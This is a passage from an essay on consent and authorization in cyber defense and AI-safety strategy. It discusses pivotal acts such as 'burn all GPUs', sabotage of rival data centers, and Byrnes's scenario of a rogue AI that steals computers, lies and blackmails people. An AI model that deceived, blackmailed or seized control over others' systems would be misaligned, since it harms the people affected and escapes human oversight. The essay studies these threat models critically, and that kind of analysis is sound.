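Another pair of Parry's cases illustrates the limits of refusal. If a patient refuses a medicinal gas on religious grounds, a doctor who pumps it into the patient's room anyway wrongs the patient, even if the gas saves the patient's life. But Parry thinks it may well be permissible for the doctor to pump the gas into a shared ward to save someone else from a debilitating disease, even though the same patient breathes it in. Likewise, if a household refuses to have its infected router repaired, a defender can still cite the benefit to the hospital that the router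 is attacking as a reason for the repair.

A critic might say that people have a duty not to refuse when refusing would leave others to die. If four of the elevator passengers want the grenade and one refuses, that refusal may make saving all five disproportionate. Parry accepts that people can have a duty to use their bodies or property in an easy rescue, but denies that they have any moral reason to help create a justification for harming innocent people. That reply is more convincing when the bystander would die than when a firm would lose an afternoon's orders.

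A person's silence is harder to interpret than a refusal. In *Intervention and Consent*, a textbook chapter on humanitarian intervention, Parry (2025) says that doctors may treat an unconscious patient who needs blood immediately, but not if the patient has a tattoo refusing transfusions. Most router owners differ from the unconscious patient because their internet providers can contact them. A defender who could ask the owners for permission but chooses not to shouldn't count their silence as agreement.

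The chapter also describes Allen Buchanan's proposal for cases where outsiders can't yet find out what people want. The outsiders would intervene just enough to let people express a view, then do no more without consent. The operation against the Coreflood botnet was similar. The authorities stopped the malware without asking the owners of the infected machines, but left its removal to them. Under this approach, an AI system that finds thousands of infected machines would do the least that stops the harm and leave lasting changes to the owners.

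### Whether a government can consent for its people

Governments often invite allies to help defend their networks. Such an invitation clearly covers the government's own computers, but whether it covers everyone else's depends on why consent matters. Parry distinguishes a community's claim to run its own affairs from each member's separate claim against interference, especially when interference puts them at risk. A representative government can plausibly waive the community's claim, and Massimo Renzo suggests that a state could do so in advance, through a treaty setting out when it would accept intervention and from whom. Individual members' claims are harder for a government to waive. If a majority can't veto the protection of a minority's basic rights, it is doubtful that a government can waive a hospital patient's claim not to face a serious risk.

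People also disagree about who should have a say. Counting every citizen would include the wrongdoers, while counting only the victims would leave out bystanders whom the intervention might harm. Counting everyone seriously affected avoids both problems but includes people in other countries. For the foreign server, that group would include the hosting company's other customers, wherever they live. A government that shelters the criminals has a poor claim to speak for those customers, so its refusal should carry less weight than theirs.

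Consent from people at risk can make a defense easier to justify. Parry thinks a danger counts less against a defense if the bystander who faces it willingly accepts it. A defender who asked the server's other customers and found they would accept a few hours offline would have a stronger case than one who guessed. The customers' government could ask them, but its agreement alone would be weak evidence of what they would accept.

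Bowen argues in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* that even when enough people have consented to make an intervention permissible, the refusal of others still affects how the intervener may carry it out. If an allied government invites help but one of its hospitals asks to be left alone, the defender should look for a way to protect the network without going through the hospital.

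### Defense on the model of air defense

Denning and Strawser give the most detailed account of how these principles apply to computer networks. They adapt US military doctrine's definition of active air defense, replacing "air and missile" with "cyber", so that active cyber defense is direct action to destroy, nullify or reduce the effectiveness of cyber threats. All other defensive measures are passive. Encryption is passive because it does nothing to an attacker. A firewall rule that always closes an unused entry point is also passive, but it becomes part of an active defense if software rewrites it to block a particular attack.

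They then sort active defenses by effect:

| Effect | Cyber example | Air-defense comparison | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Passing on hostile internet addresses | Reporting new missile threats to allies | Exposing private data |
| Collecting | Adding sensors to a network | Adding radars or sending aircraft to look | Privacy, and damage to the network |
| Blocking | Deleting hostile traffic | Shooting down incoming missiles | Cutting off legitimate traffic |
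| Preempting | Taking over criminals' command servers | Striking the launcher | Disabling systems that people rely on |

Even collecting information can do serious damage. Denning and Strawser mention that an attempt to install surveillance code in a central router may have cut off Syria's internet in 2012.

On this account, an attacker becomes liable to defensive harm by attacking unjustly, but that harm must still be necessary to block the attack and proportionate to the harm it prevents. For example, a state may escort a foreign spy plane to an airfield in peacetime but may not shoot it down.

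Denning and Strawser use a version of the doctrine of double effect to judge harm to innocent people. It allows harm that the defender foresees but does not intend, as long as the harm is proportionate and is not the means of defense. Their example is Iron Dome, Israel's system for intercepting rockets, which can drop debris on people below. They think this is permissible because the debris is likely to do much less damage than a rocket hitting a city. They are more permissive about property, and would sometimes allow even intentional damage to a bystander's property if it is necessary to stop a severe attack and the owner later receives compensation. Temporarily shutting down an innocent person's hacked computer could therefore be acceptable. But it may be impermissible if the defender can't reasonably foresee the effects, since the computer might be running a hospital's life support.

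The analogy works best for blocking. Deleting a hostile packet usually harms nobody and, unlike intercepting a rocket, leaves no debris. The analogy is weaker for preemption, because bombing a launcher in another country is an attack on that country, whatever the motive. Denning and Strawser themselves make the comparison with an offensive strike, which is hard to reconcile with their view that active cyber defense, properly understood, is not offensive. Also, the people Iron Dome puts at risk are mostly people it protects, whereas the owner of a hacked computer may get nothing from the defense. The defender should therefore need a stronger reason to put that owner at risk.

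Denning and Strawser assume that the defender already has legal authority, whether as a government body, under a court order or otherwise within the law. Their criteria cover how such a defender should act, but not how far companies may go where the law is unclear. Governments could keep security work to themselves, let private firms do only defensive work, or let them do offensive work as well. The political philosopher James Pattison argues for allowing firms to do only defensive work.

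Locke's worry supports the same conclusion. A firm that repairs a client's network has the client's authority, and the client bears most of the harm from a mistake. But when a firm breaks into a suspected attacker's server, it is judging a dispute in which one side pays its fees. The word "defensive" is too vague to set the limit, so it would be better to let firms work wherever the owner agrees and require outside authorization everywhere else. Firms would still have a role in larger operations. In 2012, for example, Microsoft ran the defense against two botnets that criminals had used to raid bank accounts, under a court order that let it keep control of their command servers.

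### Permission to act and oversight of a capability

So far, the question has been whether a defender may take a particular action. Some people will object that a powerful defensive AI is dangerous even if its owner uses it only on its own network, because it could also be used against other networks. Thieves might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the owner might change its mind. On this view, step 4 fails as soon as the company acquires the model, because having it exposes others to serious risk even if every repair is harmless.

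The objection goes too far if it treats every dangerous ability as a wrong. Kitchen knives can hurt people, and their owners don't need a license. Nozick warns that if society banned every act that might harm others, little freedom would remain. But he also sees a problem with letting people impose risks they couldn't pay for, and a stolen model used to attack hospitals everywhere could do more damage than any company could compensate. Outsiders also can't easily check how well the owner guards the model. Nozick suggests that people may stop a procedure for establishing guilt because they don't know it to be safe. Applying this to AI models goes beyond his argument, but it seems reasonable when the possible harm is this large, provided that the response is inspection and not a ban.

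This is a case for oversight, which covers what the holder could do and continues for as long as the holder has the capability. It differs from permission, which is for a particular act and should come from the people that act affects, or from someone entitled to decide for them. An overseer might inspect how the company protects the model, test what it can do, and require records of its use and prompt reports of accidents. The overseer would have no reason to approve each repair to the company's own servers, and a good inspection would not entitle the company to repair a stranger's router.

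When oversight puts others at a disadvantage, Nozick's principle of compensation applies. Suppose a government decides that a model is too dangerous for general release and allows only a few large companies to use it. A small hospital that would never have misused the model must now defend itself without it against attackers who have similar tools. If the restriction exists to make everyone else safer, the hospital has a claim to some protection in return, such as a check of its systems by an approved company. The claim is weaker if the developer simply chooses not to sell the model, since nobody has forbidden the hospital to do anything.

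The overseer can be biased too. A national regulator answers to its own citizens, and may worry less about what a domestic company's model could do to foreigners, or even welcome it. People abroad bear some of the risk, so they are owed some assurance about how the company controls the model, though that doesn't mean they should be able to veto the company's repairs to its own servers.

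## AI strategy proposals and the people they act on

Plans for safely managing the arrival of advanced AI usually begin with defenses that few people object to, such as secure software. They differ much more over how to treat a company or country that refuses to cooperate, and several involve turning off or destroying its computers.

### Defenses people choose for themselves

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants the world to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, provided they don't give more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that the two aims support each other, because easier defense gives free societies a better chance of lasting and makes it harder for someone to pose as everyone's protector and stay in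 charge for good.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an invented pandemic in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and about 60% of people follow the advice to wear masks when the testers beep and stay home if they test positive. Because air filters are already widespread, this is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies out without anyone giving orders. An air filter in one's own home is own-system hardening, and a vaccine for someone who wants it is defense of a consenting partner. Buterin had argued similarly in 2023 that the more secure the internet is, the less reason governments have to invade people's privacy or chase individual hackers across borders.

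Buterin was most convinced by the objection that there may not be time. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is only a few years away, the world may have to slow dangerous projects as well as speed up defenses. He therefore considers two measures that do impose on people.

One proposal is to extend liability. Buterin suggests making users, developers and companies that offer AI services pay for the harm they cause, and also making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over to do something catastrophic. A hospital that left its servers unpatched could then owe damages to strangers. The law would press the hospital to secure its own network, without anyone else entering it. This is less intrusive than repairing a stranger's router, because the owner decides how to fix the problem, but it is hard on owners who can't afford a fix. A legislature would have to pass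 such a rule, so owners in a democracy could at least vote for the legislators who decide on it.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would contain a component that lets them run only if all three of a set of international bodies sign an authorization every week. At least one body would have no military ties. The signatures would cover every chip at once, so nobody could use them to favor one company over another.

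Buterin thinks that just having this ability would do developers little harm. But since all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by doing nothing for a week, whether because of a real emergency, a budget dispute or pressure from a hostile government. Someone who buys a chip would know about the lock, but if every manufacturer has to include one, the buyer has little choice but to agree. A clinic that rents computing power from the buyer has agreed to even less. A shutdown would therefore be imposed on third parties who hadn't consented, though with far more outside authorization than most such actions have. It might also miss militaries, since an army with unlocked chips would keep running its AI. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe and that governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

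### Defenses that rivals can check

Drexler designed defensive stability for states that already threaten each other. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he accepts that they will keep competing for now and proposes that they prepare for a late "pivot". Analysts would study defensive systems and hold unofficial talks with counterparts in rival countries. When the arms race became frightening enough, governments would have plans ready, and AI-driven industry could carry them out quickly. Drexler expects states to be able to build so many more defensive weapons that defense wouldn't depend on each one beating an offensive weapon of the same cost.

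*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) gives the expected order in which the necessary abilities will arrive. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already good at writing code and proving theorems. Inspection methods that depend on trustworthy software come next, followed by much greater manufacturing capacity and the ability to deploy new systems at scale. Overwhelming numbers of defensive weapons come last. That order creates a period in which a state has secured its own networks but still has all its offensive weapons, so its rivals have good reason to be nervous.

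Each rival would have to verify that its own defenses work, that the other side's weapons have the limits it claims, and that the other side isn't preparing to strike. Each would also need to check the software and supply chains behind the weapons, since a hidden update might change what an interceptor does. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposed "structured transparency", which means controlling exactly what an inspector learns. The tools include redacting data, filtering an inspector's questions and limiting how often the inspector can ask them. For example, an inspector might confirm that an interceptor can't reach a foreign city without learning how it finds its targets.

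That may be hard to arrange. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, according to War on the Rocks, that arms control is rare because the access needed to check that a state is keeping its promises can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work happen in the same facility. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast biological weapons with missiles in silos, which are large, stay in one place and are fairly easy to watch from outside. A data center is more like a biology laboratory, because the same chips can be used to design a vaccine or a cyberattack.

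Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) illustrates the stakes with a simple game between two powers. If both seek defensive stability, each gets 95. If only one seeks dominance, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, each gambles on gaining or losing about 100. Drexler thinks well-informed states would cooperate if they were confident in each other.

Without that confidence, the two sides might not cooperate. Suppose the race is an even bet, with an average payoff of zero. If the rival cooperates, seeking dominance yields 100 instead of 95, and if the rival races, it yields an average of zero instead of −100. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Verification changes this if each side can detect cheating early enough to resume racing. The realistic choice is then between 95 for both sides and the race,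 and a state would need more than a 97.5% chance of winning to prefer the race. The numbers are only illustrative, and Drexler admits in a footnote that they may leave out the pleasure a government would take in crushing its rival.

If a state sees the benefits of defensive stability but its rival doesn't, Drexler would have the state press the rival to join, mainly by pointing out how dangerous the arms race is for both of them. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. If the rival understands the offer and still refuses, that suggests hostile intent, and he would regard a further military buildup as a natural response.

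The rival may find this unconvincing, since the first state is also in the arms race and is partly responsible for the danger it warns about. Drexler also acknowledges that governments will be able to make real threats, and that these can have toxic side effects. His best defense is that the rival keeps its independence, gains security, and is welcome to apply the same pressure in return. That makes the pressure easier to justify, but the rival still hasn't agreed to it.

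Most of Drexler's other steps are easy to classify. Securing software and building interceptors at home count as hardening one's own systems, and inspections that both sides accept are cooperation. The exception is surveillance of people outside the agreement. To show that well-placed AI could stop even an engineered pandemic, Drexler imagines it monitoring gene synthesis everywhere and intervening when someone tries to make a dangerous organism. He concedes that this immediately suggests dystopian possibilities. Even if two great powers agreed to the monitoring, it would also cover laboratories in countries that had not.

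### Withholding supplies and threatening sabotage

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI to win over the rest of the world. The coalition, which he called an "entente", would secure its own supply chain, develop powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It would gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, an American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, the remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete.

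He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, so he thought democracies would have to work for that result. Their chip factories and AI models belong to them, and a country that asks for help with medicine or cybersecurity is a consenting partner, although the help comes with political conditions.

Withholding chips is harder to judge. A seller that refuses to sell hasn't taken or damaged anything the buyer owns, and a country that never had the chips loses less than one whose hospitals depend on them. But a blockade works only if other sellers join it, so the coalition would probably have to pressure companies in neutral countries. Military superiority also makes any offer harder to refuse, even if nobody mentions it. Amodei's plan depends on decisions by democratic governments, not on permission from the adversaries or an international body.

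Drexler worries that if one power became confident of winning, an adversary might strike before it lost. He advises anyone whose strategy involves subjugating a nuclear superpower to look for a less risky one. Amodei could answer that adversaries would not be subjugated, because they would share in the benefits. But they would still have to give up competing, and a government that expects to lose its independence may not care how generous the terms are.

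In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy is meant to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence, because any state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spies and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers if nothing else works.

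The three think states are already close to this position, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They would make it more stable by clarifying which projects would provoke an attack, building data centers far from cities, and using AI to help with inspections. They also want states to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and make more chips at home.

Moving one's own data center away from a city affects only one's own property, although it makes the building easier to attack without harming the neighbors. Inspections would require the host's consent. Sabotage plainly acts on a third party that has not consented and may not have attacked anyone. The target may not even be building what its rivals fear, because a model for drug research and one for war can look alike from outside. The saboteur would judge its own case, as Locke feared, and no court would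 check the evidence first. Bystanders would also suffer if the data center ran a bank's payments or a hospital's records.

A state might reply that if it waited for proof, its rival would already have a superintelligence and it would be too late to resist. This is a serious argument for being ready to act, but the threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes it. Both sides must recognize that superintelligence is near, roughly agree on what counts as a bid for it, and expect sabotage to succeed. Nuclear history is discouraging, since North Korea built a bomb and nobody was willing to use enough force to stop it. Superintelligence is much harder to recognize than a bomb, and sabotage might delay it by only a few months, so a state might risk war without gaining much safety.

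### The dispute over pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long doubted that governments would act in time. He argued that once several groups can build a superintelligence, one of them will eventually build one that kills everyone. The first group with an AI it can control would therefore need to use it to stop all the others, which he called a "pivotal act". His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI models. He used it to show how drastic an adequate act would have to be, and was not recommending it.

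Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that intends to disable its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and those employees have reason to fear that a colleague will seize the AI. Other companies and governments that learn of the plan will be frightened and less willing to cooperate. A team that thinks it must act first may also act before it knows whether its AI is safe.

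Critch thought humanity should develop ways to shut down hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, but that AI companies should not plan to build them. A company that developed alarming abilities could instead demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He later wrote about pivotal outcomes, which would remove as much risk as a pivotal act but would be reached by many institutions and states together, in smaller steps.

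Several readers thought this was wishful, since governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its risk is easier to understand than the risk from AI and much less money is at stake. One reader accepted that planning to act alone has drawbacks but complained that Critch had never compared them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act. The reader thought a group acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Critch replied that such comparisons cover only the act and leave out how the intention affects everyone beforehand. The reader was right to ask for a comparison but offered no calculation either.

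Another reader asked what the team would do the day after burning the GPUs. Every government would treat the team as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. To survive, the team would have to be able to defeat the world's armies, and then it would more or less have to govern. A defender of pivotal acts conceded that burning the GPUs once would not be enough, and suggested tiny machines that would go on destroying them. The reader who had asked the question expected people to design chips that the machines didn't recognize. Burning the GPUs would then turn from a single act into permanent control over what everyone else may build.

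Under a more moderate proposal, nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that finds itself able to stop every other project should do so. This was meant to remove well-meaning teams' reason to race each other. But if everyone knows that a responsible team would disable its competitors, every leading team becomes a threat, whatever it says about its plans, and governments have a reason to seize it early. Critch's argument about intentions therefore applies to this rule too.

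Readers also used viruses as an analogy to argue about consent. One compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people favor a ban on gain-of-function research, which sounds sinister. Another thought a better comparison was a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. This reader would release it at once, because many people would die while regulators spent decades approving it. The second virus resembles Parry's case of the gas in a shared hospital ward, where saving others may outweigh one patient's refusal. Both analogies depend on the virus being harmless, but in practice the public would have only the team's word for that.

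Critch's alternative also acts on people who haven't agreed to it. One of his pivotal outcomes was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He was right about the emitters, because a pulse destroys equipment whose owner may have done nothing wrong, whereas owners can secure the internet one network at a time. Critch's approach is a real improvement because it gives more people a say in the decision, but it doesn't help the person whose equipment the emitters destroy by mistake.

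Yudkowsky later wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The essay calls for an international treaty under which governments would gather the specialized chips for large AI systems into a limited number of internationally supervised data centers. Yudkowsky admits that this relies on force, but wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the penalties for not paying taxes. If a country built a secret data center and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy the data center with conventional weapons. After a clear warning, he would apply this even to North Korea, despite its roughly 50 nuclear bombs.

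He gives two main reasons individuals should not use force themselves. It would not work because other people would soon replace any researcher or company they stopped, and shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the disaster slightly. It would also frighten people, who can't avoid violence if they don't know where it will come from. The first reason doesn't rule out a pivotal act, which is supposed to stop everyone, but the second counts against one, because if a company secretly planned to burn the world's GPUs, their owners would have no rule they could obey to avoid it.

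One reader objected that states are not always predictable and that others can have good reasons to use force, as Parliament did when it fought Charles I over norms the king was violating. Inspectors may also, in practice, be unable to find every dangerous project. *d/acc* points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a leading model for only $6 million, which makes rules based on training costs fragile. In an unpublished 2023 report, another researcher guessed that with excellent algorithms, building a general AI might cost as little as $5,000–10,000 in practice. If this is even roughly right, supervising a few large data centers would not be enough, and inspectors would have to intrude on far more people.

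The treaty's members would have consented to its rules, but in Yudkowsky's example North Korea has not. A warning lets North Korea avoid the strike, and a common rule is less arbitrary than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, where each state decides for itself when to attack, but neither the warning nor the rule amounts to consent. Yudkowsky justifies the strike by arguing that a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other, so the country can't treat it as a private matter. The argument is strong if he is right about the danger, which many of his opponents dispute.

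### Could a law-abiding AI stop a lawless one?

A gentler plan would rely on well-behaved AI systems that obey the law and work only where owners invite them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this might not be enough to stop a badly behaved one. Destroying things is generally easier than protecting them, and an attacker may need only one method that works. A bad AI can also steal computers, lie and blackmail people, while a good one has to respect property and wait for its owners' approval. The owners may be slow to approve anything drastic, especially before a disaster convinces them it is necessary.

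Suppose an AI finds a flaw in two million routers and offers every owner a repair. If 95% accept, 100,000 routers remain open. This does little harm to the other owners if an attacker only wants to steal from the machines it enters, but the harm is much greater if the attacker can use those routers to flood a hospital with traffic. Buterin's hypothetical pandemic ended even though 40% of people ignored the advice, because slowing the virus was enough to end it. Byrnes's argument is strongest for threats where a single gap can be catastrophic, such as an AI that needs only one laboratory to make a new virus.

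The best answer is that defenders can start first and with far more resources. If well-behaved AI systems control most of the world's computers, they can find most flaws before a bad AI does. Drexler's security services would be in place before anyone built a dangerous system, and he expects defenders to greatly outnumber attackers, which would make it matter less that attacking is easier. But he says that advanced AI can thwart anything if it is "properly positioned", and someone has to let it into those positions. Byrnes worries about the gap left when a laboratory refuses monitoring.

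The law can also authorize a defense that the people it affects did not ask for. A legislature could require laboratories to screen their orders, or make owners pay when an AI takes over their neglected equipment, as Buterin suggests. A court could let a defender clean infected machines. These measures close some of the gaps without leaving the decision to the defender. They work less well across borders, and they may come too late if an AI can do its damage in hours. Byrnes gives a good reason to arrange emergency powers in advance, but a defender who expects to need them should ask for them now.

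### Whether deployment is itself aggression

In a 2023 debate among AI safety researchers, one writer argued that deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work, is an act of aggression even before the AI defends or attacks anyone. The writer's reason was that the developer exposes everyone to a risk of extinction that they never accepted. Even an aligned AGI, one that does what its developer intends, would give the developer's values and interests an enormous advantage. In the writer's view, other states would foresee this, and some would rather fight than submit.

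The writer thought AGI differs from earlier technologies because it removes a check on leaders. Soldiers can mutiny and employees can quit, so anyone who wants to act on a large scale has to keep many people reasonably willing. An army of perfectly obedient machines would do whatever its owner wanted.

One critic replied that the argument would also make industrialization an act of aggression, since it transformed the world and gave some countries great power over others. The critic added that if one company built an AGI that served only itself, another could build one that served its customers, and people would buy that one. This argument holds only if the systems stay at about the same level. If one AGI improved much faster than the others, the competition would be over before customers could choose. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will develop.

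Another critic argued that the aggression comes later, when someone builds an army of robots and uses it to impose the AGI's values. On this view, the Wright brothers are not to blame for bombing. That is a fair defense of a developer who sells an AI service, but not of one who plans to use the AGI to shut down everyone else's, because that developer is deploying it partly to carry out the attack.

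"Aggression" is a reasonable word for that plan. Ordinary deployment is more accurately described as imposing a risk on others, which may justify inspections and limits but doesn't by itself justify a missile strike. Rivals may be unable to tell which kind of developer they face, so a developer who wants them to stay calm needs to let them check. The writer who made the charge thought states should agree to stop AGI altogether and enforce the agreement, though he would have considered an AI that only blocked dangerous AIs fairly peaceful.

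The proposals ask very different people for permission:

| Proposal | What it touches | Who consents | Authorization its author asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/acc (Buterin) | People's own homes, bodies and computers | Each user | None |
| Liability for hacked equipment (Buterin) | The finances of equipment owners | Voters, through their legislature | Legislation |
| Emergency pause (Buterin) | Industrial AI chips worldwide | Chip buyers, weakly; not their customers | Weekly signatures from three international bodies |
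| Defensive stability (Drexler) | Each state's forces, and rivals under pressure to join | States that accept inspection | Agreement between rivals; none for the pressure |
| Entente (Amodei) | Adversaries' supplies and military position | Coalition members and countries that accept its offers | Decisions by democratic governments |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Rivals' AI projects and data centers | Nobody, except to inspections | None beyond the attacking state's own decision |
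| "Burn all GPUs" (Yudkowsky's illustration) | Every GPU in the world | Nobody | None |
| Pivotal outcomes (Critch) | Anything from network security to suspect hardware | The institutions and states that take part | Cooperation among many institutions and states |
| Treaty in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* | AI chips everywhere, including in countries outside the treaty | Countries that sign | An international treaty that states enforce |
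| Halting AGI as aggression (2023 debate) | Every AGI project | States that join the agreement | A multinational agreement |

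## Models and measurements of how defense at home burdens outsiders

Outsiders may have reason to object even to the mildest of these proposals, such as securing software or building interceptors at home. Such defenses can frighten a rival into arming or send attackers to someone with weaker protection. Political scientists have spent decades modeling how rivals react, while economists have measured how precautions displace crime, mostly by studying car theft.

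### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states can rarely protect themselves as harmlessly as a householder who puts bars on the windows, because much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any country's coast and cut off its trade. Germany's colonies and merchant ships were therefore vulnerable in every quarrel with Britain, whatever the British intended.

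The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them can't invade anybody, so it can become safer without worrying its neighbors. The other is whether attack or defense has the advantage. This is partly a matter of cost, because an arms race is less likely if a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense. It is also a matter of timing, because a crisis is more dangerous if whoever strikes first does better. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

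| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first | States worry each other, but all can be fairly safe |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay | Peaceful states have little to fear |

Governments act on what they believe about these variables, and they can be badly wrong. In 1914 most governments expected the attacker to win quickly. Jervis argues that if they had known how much trenches and machine guns would help the defender, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and nobody would have gained by striking first.

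Even a fort can help an aggressor. Jervis cites Churchill's report that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their foreign policies once German fortifications kept France out. Forts built entirely on German soil would make it harder for France to help anyone on the other side of Germany.

If neither side can protect its cities from nuclear attack, each relies on being able to retaliate, so a system that protects one side's cities weakens the other side's only protection. Jervis therefore classes city defenses as offensive. He classes missile submarines as defensive because they can destroy cities in retaliation but are poor at finding and sinking the other side's submarines.

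### The arithmetic of a missile shield

Suppose a rival has 100 missiles, of which 10 would survive a surprise attack. Without a shield, 100 arrive if the rival strikes first and 10 if it retaliates. A shield that stops 80% cuts those numbers to 20 and 2.

Twenty nuclear missiles would still be a catastrophe, so the shield's owner isn't safe if the rival strikes first. But if the owner strikes first, it can expect only two missiles in return, and a ruthless government might accept two when it would not have accepted ten. In this sense, the shield helps its owner most when the owner strikes first. The rival can work this out too, and in a crisis it may launch before it loses most of its missiles.

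The shield stops 80 missiles when its owner is attacked first, compared with 8 when the owner strikes first and the rival retaliates. Deterrence depends on whether enough retaliation gets through to make the owner hold back. The two missiles that get through still deter an owner that won't risk losing one city, but if it would take the threat of losing five cities to deter the owner, the shield removes the rival's deterrent.

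The rival can respond in several ways, with very different results for the owner:

| Situation | Rival's missiles | Survive a first strike | Shield stops | Arrive if rival strikes first | Arrive if rival retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 10 | 0% | 100 | 10 |
| Shield | 100 | 10 | 80% | 20 | 2 |
| Rival builds more missiles | 500 | 50 | 80% | 100 | 10 |
| Rival hides its missiles better | 100 | 50 | 80% | 20 | 10 |
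| Owner improves both detection and shield | 100 | 5 | 90% | 10 | 0.5 |

If the rival builds 400 more missiles, it can again retaliate with ten, but the owner again faces 100, as it did before it paid for the shield. If the rival instead hides its existing missiles better, it can also retaliate with ten, but the owner faces only 20. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, likewise found that the types of weapons and how states base them matter more for stability than the number of weapons.

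These sums assume one warhead per missile, no decoys, no bombers, and a shield that stops the same share of a large attack as of a small one. A real shield might run out of interceptors. If it had 80 that never missed, 20 missiles would get through in a first strike and none in retaliation, which would favor an attacker even more. The sums also leave out the shield owner's ability to retaliate, which gives the rival a strong reason not to start a war. And they assume that both governments know the numbers, but a nervous rival may think the shield can do far more than it can.

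Using a more detailed model, RAND researchers Kent and Thaler (1990) reached a similar conclusion in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. They found that nationwide defenses against the other superpower's missiles generally make a first strike more tempting. But they thought a limited defense might stop an accidental launch or a small country's attack without having that effect. In the simple example, a shield that could stop only two missiles would deal with an accident and still let eight of the ten retaliating missiles through. The first phase of the American plan at the time seemed to them to exceed the safe level.

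In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters (2026) argues that the United States can no longer rely on mutual vulnerability, because any two of the three nuclear powers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. The two-sided calculations can't test that argument, but they suggest a difficulty with acting on it, because a shield large enough for two rivals together will look excessive to each of them separately.

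### The treaty that limited shields

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), usually known as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, made each country's missile defense at home subject to agreement with the other. Neither could defend its whole territory against missiles. Each could place up to 100 interceptors around its capital and another 100 around a field of missile silos, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Defending silos helps missiles survive a first strike without protecting cities. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.

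The agreement was less of a sacrifice than it may appear, because the Johnson and Nixon administrations thought a defense against a large Soviet attack was infeasible anyway, according to Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025). Either side could also leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

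The end of the treaty offers a rough test of the theory. A simple version predicts that Russia would have built more missiles, but the United States and Russia agreed to further cuts in their nuclear forces in 2002, as the Congressional Research Service points out. In 2018, however, Vladimir Putin announced new weapons designed to get past missile defenses and said Russia had worked on them intensively since the American withdrawal, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russia had other reasons to modernize. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) relates Russian and Chinese modernization to improvements in American long-range precision strike as well as missile defense.

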